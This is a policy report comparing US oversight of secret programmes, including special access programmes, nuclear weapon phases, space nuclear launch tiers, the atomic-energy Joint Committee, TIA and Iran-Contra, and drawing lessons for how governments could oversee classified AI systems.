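Ending a special access program (SAP) doesn't necessarily end the work, because officials can move the secret to ordinary classification and keep using the weapon the program covered. The oversight committee could also renew an AI system's SAP status every year without examining its error rate, so other offices have to catch such problems. The comptroller leads budget reviews, and the director of operational test and evaluation chooses which SAPs that buy weapons or equipment will receive testing oversight.

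The Pentagon requires separate approvals for using a capability protected by a special access program (SAP). Officials may first tell military commanders about a secret capability, such as an AI model, but this doesn't authorize them to plan with it or use it. A further decision, called apportionment, makes it available for planning and operations. For some capabilities, the defence secretary or the president must also approve deployment and use.

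### The phases of a nuclear weapon

The United States controls the development of nuclear weapons more directly, by dividing a weapon's life into phases. The system goes back to a 1953 agreement between the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then built the weapons. It now has seven phases:

1. Concept study
2. Feasibility study, followed by a closer look at design and cost
3. Development engineering
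4. Production engineering
5. First production
6. Full production and service in the stockpile
7. Retirement and dismantlement

Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council in 1986 to coordinate this work. It brings together senior Pentagon officials and the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that designs and builds warheads. The council decides, among other things, whether a weapon should move from study into development engineering. Major refurbishments of existing warheads go through their own series of steps, numbered 6.1 to 6.6, so these weapons are also reviewed when engineers redesign part of them.

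The council can be a stronger check than a committee within one department. The Pentagon sets the military requirement and provides the missile or aircraft, while the Energy Department provides the warhead. Neither can finish a weapon alone, so each has some power to delay the other. But their interests overlap, since both exist partly to maintain the nuclear arsenal.

Physical production also gives reviewers natural stopping points. A concept study produces a report, development produces a tested design, and first production yields a warhead that inspectors can examine. Building the factory tools for a new warhead takes years and a lot of money, which Congress must provide. An AI developer can copy a finished model to thousands of computers in an afternoon, which would leave officials little time to act between the first working copy and full production. An approval gate for AI would therefore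 have to come earlier, before training or before release.

Approval to develop a warhead is separate from approval to use it. The president approves the size of the stockpile, and only the president can order a nuclear strike.

### Launching nuclear systems into space

For nuclear-powered spacecraft, the estimated danger determines who must approve the launch. President Trump set out this system in 2019 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 20 (NSPM-20), *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*.

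NSPM-20 replaced launch rules from 1977. Two NASA officials, Forsbacka and Helton (2024), explain in *Evolution of NASA's Nuclear Flight Safety program to infuse risk leadership* that those rules treated almost all nuclear systems alike regardless of risk. The government also assembled a new review panel for each mission, so how much risk reviewers would accept depended partly on who was on the panel.

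The new system has three tiers. It measures radiation doses in rem and amounts of radioactive material in multiples of "A2", an international transport-safety value that allows the hazards of different materials to be compared. An average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources, so 25 rem is about 40 years' worth.

| Tier | What puts a launch in this tier | Who approves a government launch |
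|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material of up to 100,000 times the A2 value | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | More material than that; or a chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 of an accident that gives someone 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor fuelled with uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | Head of the sponsoring agency, after an interagency safety review |
| III | A chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 of an accident that gives someone more than 25 rem; or a reactor that uses any other nuclear fuel | The president, after an interagency safety review; for civilian missions, the president's science office may approve instead |

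NSPM-20 also sets safety guidelines that mission planners should try to meet in every tier. The chance of an accident that gives a member of the public between 0.025 and 5 rem should be no more than 1 in 100. For 5 to 25 rem the limit is 1 in 10,000, and for more than 25 rem it is 1 in 100,000.

A planned military mission shows how the thresholds work. In April 2026 the White House (2026) told the Pentagon to pursue a reactor in orbit by 2031, if money is available. The plan is part of the National Initiative for American Space Nuclear Power, according to Breaking Defense's *White House wants Pentagon to demo nuclear space power by 2031* (2026). Suppose the designers choose uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent, and analysts estimate a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of an accident that exposes someone to more than 25 rem of radiation.

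Any reactor falls into at least Tier II. This one stays in Tier II because its fuel is enriched to less than 20 per cent and its estimated risk is half the Tier III threshold. The defence secretary may approve the launch after the interagency review.

If a design change raises the estimate to 1 in 400,000, the president must approve the launch because the risk is two and a half times the Tier III threshold, though still only a quarter of the maximum in the safety guideline. If the designers instead choose uranium enriched to 93 per cent, the president must approve the launch however small the accident risk, because such fuel could also be used in a bomb.

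A standing Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board examines the safety analysis for Tier II and Tier III launches. Its members come from NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation, with the nuclear regulator joining when appropriate. They start work soon after the mission has a basic design, when changes are still fairly cheap. The board looks for gaps in the sponsoring agency's analysis, but it does not conduct its own analysis and cannot veto a launch. For national security reasons, the head of the sponsoring agency may restrict which members take part, after consulting the national security adviser. A secret military reactor could therefore get a weaker outside review than a civilian one with the same risk.

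NSPM-20 has a rule for work that goes beyond its original safety case. Engineers can write a safety report for a reactor design that defines an "envelope" of conditions in which they have shown it to be safe. A later mission can rely on the report if it stays within that envelope, but otherwise needs additional analysis of whatever is different.

The tiers depend on estimates that may be less precise than the cutoffs between them. A NASA-led working group concluded in 2022 that space reactors lacked agreed standards in several important areas, including methods of safety and risk analysis, according to Forsbacka and Helton. Two competent teams could plausibly put the same reactor on different sides of the 1 in 1,000,000 line. The sponsoring agency, which wants to launch, is responsible for having the analysis prepared.

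Estimating the risk of an AI system would be harder still. Engineers can crash-test a fuel container and model how wind would spread its contents. They have no comparable way to estimate whether the chance that a model will attack the wrong network is 1 in 1,000,000, especially in conditions nobody tested. The parts of NSPM-20 that don't require a probability estimate, such as the limit on fuel enrichment, would transfer most easily to AI. An AI rule could similarly send a decision to a higher official whenever a model can act without a person's approval.

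### How the four systems differ

| | Covert action | SAPs | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A proposed covert action; under the 40 Committee, the CIA director's view of its sensitivity and cost | A request for special secrecy | A move to the next major phase | The material, the fuel and the estimated accident risk |
| Who can say no | The president; formerly also the committee | The deputy defence secretary for novel secrets that need a new SAP; lower officials for most additions | The Nuclear Weapons Council at major steps; also the president | The agency head or, in Tier III, the president or the science office |
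| Does approval expire? | Usually within a year under the 40 Committee; the law sets no expiry date for a finding | Annual review of the need for secrecy | No fixed date, but approval for one phase does not cover later ones | Approval covers one launch; agencies should review safety reports on reactor designs every year |
| What happens if work outgrows its approval | The president must report significant changes to Congress | A change of scope goes back for review, but an addition may not count as one | A major redesign goes through new steps | Extra safety analysis, and possibly a higher tier |

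The 40 Committee had the strictest expiry rule of the four, but it did little good because members could renew an operation without studying it. An expiry date works best if the project's managers must produce new evidence to get an extension. For an AI system, that evidence could be fresh test results on current data.

The systems also differ in how much say officials have over whether a review is required. The CIA's director had wide discretion over what went to the 40 Committee. An agency head has less discretion under NSPM-20, because a reactor with highly enriched fuel goes to Tier III whatever he thinks of the risk. Pentagon officials have more freedom when they decide whether a secret is "new and novel", and two of them could reasonably disagree about a model that does an old job in a new way.

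### How small steps can defeat a gate

A review requirement that applies only above a certain size fails if people divide a large project into pieces below that size. Under the CIA's old guideline, ten projects of $20,000 each would have cost $200,000 in total, but none would have counted as large because each was under the $25,000 threshold. This could have happened without any intent to avoid review, if managers opened a new project for each contact, as the CIA's manual described.

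Risk adds up in the same way. The 2026 White House plan asked the Energy Department whether industry could produce up to four space reactors within five years. If each of four launches had a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one would be about 1 in 500,000. A single launch with a 1 in 500,000 risk would need Tier III approval, but agency heads could approve the four launches separately because NSPM-20 applies its thresholds to each launch.

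The parts of an AI system can also change one another's effects. Suppose an intelligence agency gets approval in March for a model that summarises intercepted messages. In June it gives the model maps of foreign computer networks. In September it lets the model run intrusion software on a practice network, and in December it lets the model use that software on real networks without an officer's approval. Each change may look modest compared with the one before, but the December system is a different kind of tool from the one officials approved in March, and a mistake could disable a foreign hospital.

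If reviewers compare each version only with the one before it, they may never notice how much the system has changed overall. They can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one they examined in full. They also need someone outside the project to decide when a change is large enough for another full review, because the project's managers have a deadline to meet and therefore a reason to avoid one.

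Approving a project in small steps can also make it harder to stop. By December the agency has paid for the software, trained its officers and perhaps promised results to a military commander. Refusing the last step would waste more money and embarrass more people than refusing the first, even though the last step is the most dangerous. Officials can reduce this pressure by deciding in March which test results would stop the project in December.

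Small steps can still be useful. A test on a practice network, for example, can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. Nuclear weapon development also proceeds in small steps, but its phases work better as approval points because the sequence is set before the project starts, and reviewers know that each phase is part of building a weapon. Reviewers don't get that warning when a team decides its next step as it goes along.

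Requiring senior officials to review everything would probably make their reviews less thorough. After 1974 the CIA grouped the projects it had not submitted individually and sent them to the president together, but a president who receives a long list of minor projects is unlikely to study each one. If the deputy defence secretary had to approve every weekly update to an AI model, he would probably do what the 40 Committee did and approve most of them after a quick call.

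NASA has tried to save its reviewers' time by defining a category of very weak, low-risk radioactive sources. Missions that carry them only have to notify its safety office. An agency could treat AI updates similarly, letting engineers retrain a model freely but requiring new approval before it gets new data, new tools or more freedom to act. That rule would have caught the changes in June, September and December. It would miss an ability the model picked up during retraining, so engineers would also have to test each new version for abilities nobody had asked for.

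## What does the history of atomic weapons oversight show?

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, also grew in small steps, and no approval step stopped it. People who favour a government project to build advanced AI often cite it as a model. The years after the war are at least as useful for designing oversight, because Congress then gave a single committee expert staff, access to secrets and unusual power over the executive branch. In late 1949 that committee had to take a position on the hydrogen bomb.

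### Who ran the Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt limited decisions about the bomb to a very small group of people. From late 1941, the Top Policy Group was mainly responsible for broad policy. OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, lists its members as Vice President Henry Wallace, War Secretary Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush also coordinated the research and had the final say on recommendations for construction contracts.

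In September 1942, soon after General Leslie Groves took command of the project for the Army, the government added a Military Policy Committee. According to the committee's progress report, which the National Security Archive has published, it was in general charge of developing and making the bombs and planning their use. Its members were Bush (with Conant as his alternate), an admiral and two generals. One of the generals was Groves, who therefore sat on the committee that supervised him. The Top Policy Group kept its authority over broad policy.

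This arrangement let a few people who understood the project settle questions quickly, but none of them had the job of arguing against it. Secrecy also made the written record incomplete. The physicist Henry Smyth noted in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's public account of the project, that documents often left out the importance of plutonium and even the bomb itself. Even an auditor with every clearance would have struggled to find out later why the leaders had made their choices.

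### From laboratory to factory

"No single decision created the American atomic bomb project," according to Atomic Archive's online history *The Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt's approval of a report by Vannevar Bush in January 1942 released money and brought in the government's most senior officials. By the time Roosevelt approved full-scale work on 28 December, earlier commitments had made his decision almost inevitable.

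According to the Nuclear Museum, Bush and Conant turned to the Army because their research committee lacked the resources for full-scale construction. The scientists were still considering four ways to separate the type of uranium that could fuel a bomb from ordinary uranium. Groves insisted on choosing among them by the end of 1942, since building plants for all four would strain even a top-priority project.

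Plutonium, the other possible fuel, was developed more nearly in stages. Scientists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. A pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, started up in November 1943, and the first full-size reactor at Hanford, Washington, followed in September 1944. But workers had begun building Hanford before the pilot reactor ran. The Army also began building an enormous uranium plant at Oak Ridge before anyone had made a satisfactory version of the filter it needed.

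Overlapping the stages saved time in a war against a country that might have been building its own bomb. It also meant the pilot results could be used to improve the factories but came too late to inform the decision to build them.

### How Congress paid for a bomb it did not know about

The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion, and almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. Congressional leaders helped hide the money in appropriations bills and told other members that it was for the war effort and could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. In 1944 alone, Congress approved $800 million through a clause that Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* calls innocuous.

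That February, Stimson, Marshall and Bush told three House leaders about the bomb: Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. In June, officials told four senators: party leaders Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, who were senior members of the subcommittee on military spending. That makes seven lawmakers, the number given in the podcast *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), although Statecraft gives eight.

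Members outside this group got very little when they asked. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, dropped his inquiry into the project at Stimson's request. In 1945 Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the House subcommittee for military spending, complained that the War Department would not give him details. Patterson (1945), the department's under secretary, recorded how he and Groves responded. He told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself, that it was the department's most secret and most important, and that Bush backed it. He also rebuked Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer.

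So legislators could fund the project but had no practical way to monitor it, and even those who knew the secret had to rely on the people asking for the money. Secrecy kept information from Congress more effectively than from spies. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood, 2014, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*), and Soviet intelligence, which had sources at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, knew far more about the bomb than nearly every member of Congress.

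### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After Hiroshima, the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy. President Truman endorsed it at first but privately withdrew his support when the White House realised that it would severely limit his power to remove the people in charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the replacement bill, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

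McMahon's act divided authority among four bodies:

- The Atomic Energy Commission, made up of five civilians, ran the programme. It owned all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and the armed forces received weapons only when the president directed the Commission to deliver them.
- The General Advisory Committee, nine experts whom the president appointed, advised the Commission on scientific and technical questions.
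- The Military Liaison Committee represented the armed services. If it objected to something the Commission did, it could send the dispute to the service secretaries, who could take it to the president.
- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the Commission for Congress. It had nine members from each house, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats.

Congress spent little time on the design of the Joint Committee. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 book is still the main study of the committee, suggested that a wartime arrangement may have been the precedent. In their account, the chairs of four committees had approved the hidden budget requests for the bomb and served as an informal joint committee.

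### What made the Joint Committee so powerful

The act required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed". Congress later used the same words for the intelligence committees, which have never been as influential, so the wording alone cannot explain the Joint Committee's influence.

Some of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's influence came from other legal powers. All atomic energy bills in either house went to the committee, the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. When the House and Senate passed different versions of its bills, its members negotiated the compromise. The committee had about 20 staff, at a time when the law limited most standing committees to four professionals and six clerks. In 1954 Congress extended to the Pentagon the duty to keep the committee informed about atomic work, and required every other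 agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy.

From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit any plan to share restricted atomic data with another country to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for 30 days, during which Congress could block it. Congress later applied similar rules to some contracts and to classification decisions. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of legislative veto in 1983, so a joint committee for AI, which some people now propose, could not have one. The Pentagon must wait 30 days before starting a new special access program, but Congress can stop the program only by passing a law.

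The rest of the committee's strength came from its monopoly on information. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the United States had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Most other members of Congress knew little about atomic energy and followed the committee's lead whenever it was united.

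The committee also insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending. This let it change plans before the Commission had committed to them, which a committee notified afterwards can rarely do. But this early involvement also made the committee partly responsible for the results. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which policies the committee decided and which the Commission did.

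### The hydrogen bomb decision

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wrote a memorandum urging his colleagues to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a far larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) said he believed his memorandum had started the debate.

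The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, whether to begin an all-out effort. Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against it.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed the Super partly for technical reasons. It gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but warned that nobody could be sure of a design without building and exploding it. If it worked, engineers could make it as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium. Six members therefore feared it might become "a weapon of genocide" and said the country should never produce it. They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, the existing American stockpile could deter its use. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the weapon just as strongly but wanted to invite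 other countries to join a pledge against it.

These men did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they called for more atomic weapons for the battlefield and asked the Commission to study how to make more fissionable material. They also recommended new reactors that could produce tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the Super would need. The majority wanted the Commission and its contractors to understand that these reactors were not a step towards the Super, evidently because they saw that having the reactors could make it easier to decide to build it.

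The Commission normally decided on new weapons itself after consulting the Pentagon, but it referred this decision to Truman because of its importance. In his memorandum *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949), the Commission's chair, reported that he and two other members opposed the weapon. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the Pentagon agreed. Henry Smyth, who was now a commissioner and voted with Lilienthal, argued that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than an order to go ahead at full speed.

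The commissioners also told Truman why he needed to decide soon. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee had just visited laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos and returned eager for an immediate, top-priority programme. McMahon, the committee's chair, planned to convene the full committee within weeks.

McMahon then pressed Truman in a letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He calculated that it would take about 143 ordinary atomic bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He acknowledged that Moscow covered only about 120 square miles, but listed fleets, airfields and oil fields as other targets. Above all, he feared that the Soviet Union would get the Super first, in which case, he wrote, catastrophe would be "all but certain".

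McMahon had visited the laboratories and knew the programme well. He thought intensive work on a hydrogen bomb might succeed by early 1952, and the United States did explode its first hydrogen device that November, though with a design nobody had thought of in 1949. But Oppenheimer's group, who knew the physics far better, came to the opposite conclusion. They and McMahon disagreed mainly about how the Soviet Union would behave and what risks were worth taking, and a better briefing would not have settled that.

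The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) sided with McMahon, saying that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon and that the United States had to find out whether it would work.

Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. According to *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*, the committee was to advise him on atomic orders that affected all three members' organisations. Neither the scientists nor Congress had a seat. Lilienthal signed the committee's recommendation to go ahead despite serious doubts.

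On 31 January 1950, in a letter in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to determine whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible. The Commission and the Defense Department would jointly set the scale and pace of the work. Truman was less precise in public. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that he had told the Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

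Formally, Truman escalated in stages, approving a feasibility study and leaving production for later. His advisers saw the weakness in this plan. In a recommendation quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the special committee raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge later decisions.

Truman's letter told officials to work on the hydrogen bomb's other components and on a way to deliver it at the same time, according to a later official memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. In March 1950, before scientists had a design that would work, he approved preparations to produce the bomb's materials in quantity so that there would be no delay after a successful test.

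### Did the Joint Committee restrain the programme or promote it?

The Joint Committee's leaders promoted the hydrogen bomb, but how much they affected the outcome is less clear. The Commission's memorandum supports the claim that pressure from the committee made an early decision harder to avoid. People credited the committee with the decision itself, as the political scientist H. L. Nieburg, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, noted in 1962, but that is probably too generous. Strauss started the debate, the Joint Chiefs wanted the weapon, and Truman would have faced a Soviet atomic bomb whoever chaired the committee.

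Green and Rosenthal, who studied the committee's whole record up to 1960, found that it was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began urging a "willing but cautious" Commission to expand. They thought its "positive sense of mission" set it apart. In their view, ordinary committees would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy and left the country with less advanced technology. This finding is worrying because the committee was supposed to check the programme, though an admirer of the programme could take it as praise.

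The physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged that the scientific advisers whom Truman overruled had been basically correct. He compared the Soviet and American programmes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in Scientific American in 1975. If York is right, the best-informed legislators in the country helped push the president into a mistake.

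Soviet evidence undercuts the advisers' hope that the United States could lead by example. Both countries began high-priority work on hydrogen bombs at about the same time, so the Soviet program was not a response to Truman's announcement. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This evidence does not refute the advisers' other argument, that a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have deterred the Soviet Union from using a hydrogen bomb.

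The committee did sometimes make the arsenal safer. In 1960 some of its members toured bases in Europe where allied aircraft carried American nuclear weapons, and they were shocked by how little prevented an allied pilot from using one. Their report helped persuade the Kennedy administration to fit the weapons with coded locks. The members needed access and technical help to find the problem, but they could support fixing it without wanting fewer weapons. On this record, an expert committee that believes in a programme can be good at finding its faults but poor at asking whether it should go ahead.

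### Why Congress abolished the committee

From 1954 the Joint Committee put more of its effort into civilian nuclear power, and it eventually lost its support because of that enthusiasm. By the early 1970s, critics objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the Commission into two agencies in 1974 and gave other committees a share of the Joint Committee's work. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

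Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had begun to disagree with one another, so the committee could no longer expect the rest of Congress to follow it. House Democrats stripped it of most of its power in January 1977, partly because they wanted more attention to public health and the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress abolished it later that year.

In 2004, long after Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested it as a model for overseeing intelligence, but the Senate's reforms that year did not create a joint committee. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the model would transfer well, because many legislators care about intelligence and would not defer to a small panel. The Joint Committee had also never worked under a Congress in which different parties controlled the two houses.

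### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it fails

Some of the history of atomic oversight applies to classified AI with little change. Few legislators can judge a model's test results, so most would defer to a specialist committee, as they did on atomic energy. A fear of coming second, like McMahon's, also appears in arguments about China and AI. A study limited to whether an AI system is possible can prejudge the decision to deploy it, as the hydrogen bomb study prejudged production.

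The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissionable material and put one agency in charge of it, so the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew whom to question. Private companies, by contrast, own most frontier AI models, so a committee with the same powers over a single AI agency would not oversee most developers.

Copying is an even harder problem for overseers. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so an inspector who knew that a reactor had produced 60 kilograms would know that this was enough for only about ten such bombs. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a set of computer files that costs almost nothing to copy. A thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place, so a stock count would not reveal the theft.

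Overseers of atomic weapons also had time to deliberate. In 1949 the Commission expected the Super to take at least three years, so Truman could spend three months on the decision without holding up a finished weapon. An AI company can release a new model within three months, and an agency can give an existing model new tools in a day. A committee that wanted to be consulted before a decision was made would have to hear about it much sooner.

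AI also has no equivalent of fissionable material, the scarce substance that every atomic weapon must contain. Data and software are easy to move, and many of the methods are public. Computing hardware comes closest, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. The data centres that house them also use enough electricity to be hard to hide. An overseer could count the chips and ask what each large group of them is used for.

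But an overseer can infer much less about the result from chips than from plutonium. The same data centre can train a model to plan cyberattacks one month and another to forecast the weather the next. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Counting chips could therefore help an overseer notice a large training project, but it would not reveal a copied model or a new use for a model an agency already had.

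## When have informed legislators changed or stopped a secret programme?

In 2003 Congress closed a Pentagon project that developed software for finding terrorists in large databases, but parts of it reportedly continued at another agency under new names. Legislators also tried to limit a covert war in Nicaragua, surveillance without warrants and the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. Some knew about these programmes years before most of their colleagues did, but they could rarely change them.

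### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a group of research projects at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the agency that funds the Pentagon's more speculative technology. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, pitched it a month after the September 11 attacks as "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). He wanted software that could search government databases and private records, such as card purchases and travel bookings, for signs of a coming attack. He first planned to classify the project, but it went ahead in public, which helped attract new ideas.

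Congress could read about Total Information Awareness (TIA) in DARPA's budget request for 2003, but few people outside the field noticed the programme until newspapers attacked it in late 2002. A Pentagon official put its cost for the year at $10 million, which covered only the work of joining its parts together. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* put the total for all sixteen projects in Poindexter's office at $137.5 million.

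Because TIA was public, the research service could also test the idea behind it. The service imagined a database of a million records, 5,000 of them belonging to terrorists, and software that flagged 30 per cent of the terrorists and 30 per cent of everyone else. Investigators would have to check 300,000 people to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 people for each terrorist found. DARPA replied that it would use several methods in turn to eliminate false leads.

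In February 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden on the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness (TIA) programme. It would cut off TIA's funding unless the administration sent a detailed report on every TIA project by 20 May or the president certified that national security required the research to continue. It also barred the Pentagon from deploying any part of TIA, or transferring it to another agency, unless Congress had specifically authorised and funded the step. The ban exempted military operations overseas and foreign intelligence work against non-Americans.

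The Pentagon met the deadline and changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the programme's name. In July the press revealed that Poindexter's office was studying a market in which analysts could bet on likely attacks, and the Pentagon forced him to resign. In September Congress cut off TIA's funding and ordered DARPA to close the office immediately.

The funding ban, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), covered TIA, its components and any successor anywhere in the government. But it exempted a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which only the classified annex described. Agencies could deploy these tools in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work that took place wholly overseas or was aimed wholly at non-US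 citizens.

According to Government Executive, the exempted programme was TIA. In late 2003, a research unit at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took over TIA's experimental network and renamed it. PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*, citing the magazine National Journal, identifies two of the contracts that moved. A $19 million contract to build the prototype became "Basketball", and $3.7 million of work on anticipating attacks became "Topsail". The unit dropped a multimillion-dollar privacy project and plans for audit trails that would have permanently recorded any abuse by users.

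These details come from documents and former officials. The NSA declined to provide information about the network, so outsiders can't tell how much the agency used the tools. If the account is right, Congress ended the public part of the programme, and the part that survived lost its main safeguards.

The limit on deployment may also have been weaker than it looked. Before the ban, investigators had used the test network to search for links among interrogation reports from Guantánamo Bay. An official could call that an experiment rather than a deployment.

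The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) came out in December, too late to affect the vote. It criticised DARPA for not assessing the programme's effect on privacy, and senior officials for limited early supervision, but did not find that anyone had violated privacy. The law did not require privacy assessments for intelligence systems, so the surviving work faced fewer rules where it had moved.

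Wyden, who had applauded the end of TIA in a 2003 statement, sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a public hearing in February 2006, he asked whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. The Director of National Intelligence and the FBI director said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when the network moved there, asked to answer in closed session.

### The Boland amendments and Iran-Contra

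Congress wrote the exemption for TIA's successor. In the 1980s, by contrast, officials including Poindexter evaded a funding ban. In 1981, the CIA had begun arming the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It told the intelligence committees about the operation, and the press soon reported much of it.

In December 1982 Congress barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. This was the first of the limits named after Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. The administration continued to aid the Contras, saying that it only wanted to stop Nicaragua from arming rebels in El Salvador. In 1984 senators discovered that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours. Barry Goldwater, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported the Contras but was furious that the CIA had not properly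 informed him. That October Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other body "involved in intelligence activities" from funding the Contras' war.

The ban stopped the CIA's funding, but staff of the National Security Council, chiefly Oliver North, raised money for the Contras from foreign governments and private donors and arranged arms deliveries. Some officials argued that the ban did not cover the council because it was not an intelligence body. The staff also gave the Contras part of the proceeds from secret missile sales to Iran, which the administration hoped would free American hostages. President Reagan authorized those sales in a January 1986 finding, in which he told the CIA not to notify Congress.

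In 1985 and 1986, members of the House Intelligence Committee asked the White House about press reports on North. Officials lied to them, denying that he was raising money or giving military advice. The scheme collapsed in late 1986, after Nicaraguan troops shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine revealed the missile sales.

Congress held joint hearings the next year. A court convicted Poindexter of several felonies in 1990, but an appeals court overturned the convictions a year later, according to Government Executive. In 1991 Congress responded by writing most of today's rules on findings into law.

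### Warrantless surveillance and telephone records

On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain calls and emails into and out of the United States without the warrants that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required. One party to each communication was supposed to have links to al-Qaeda. The NSA also collected records of telephone calls and internet use in bulk.

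Apart from the officials involved, only eight members of Congress knew about the surveillance programme, and they had sworn to keep it secret, according to ABC News' *Tempers Flare Over Spy Program at Rare Public Intel Hearing*. One was Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In July 2003 he sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could not properly evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers, and that it reminded him of TIA. He locked away a copy as proof of his concern, and the surveillance continued.

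The administration had restricted access almost as tightly among its own lawyers. Until May 2003 John Yoo was the only lawyer cleared for the programme in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that tells the executive what the law allows. Even his supervisor did not know about it. Yoo concluded that Congress could not restrict the president's power to order warrantless searches for national security. He did not discuss a section of the surveillance act that appears to restrict this power even in wartime, by allowing surveillance without a warrant for only 15 days after a declaration of war. He also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

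His successors found these problems when they read his work. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that the programme was lawful. The White House called in the congressional leaders who knew about it. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that they had wanted the surveillance to continue, but several of them denied this. Bush first renewed the programme without the Justice Department's signature, then changed part of it after senior officials prepared to resign. Unlike the lawyers, the legislators had no documents to study and no signature to withhold.

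The New York Times revealed the surveillance in December 2005. At the public hearing two months later, Senator Carl Levin asked Hayden how many people's communications the NSA had intercepted. Hayden said he knew the number but was not allowed to give it to most of the committee, even in closed session. Only the chair and vice chair had received it.

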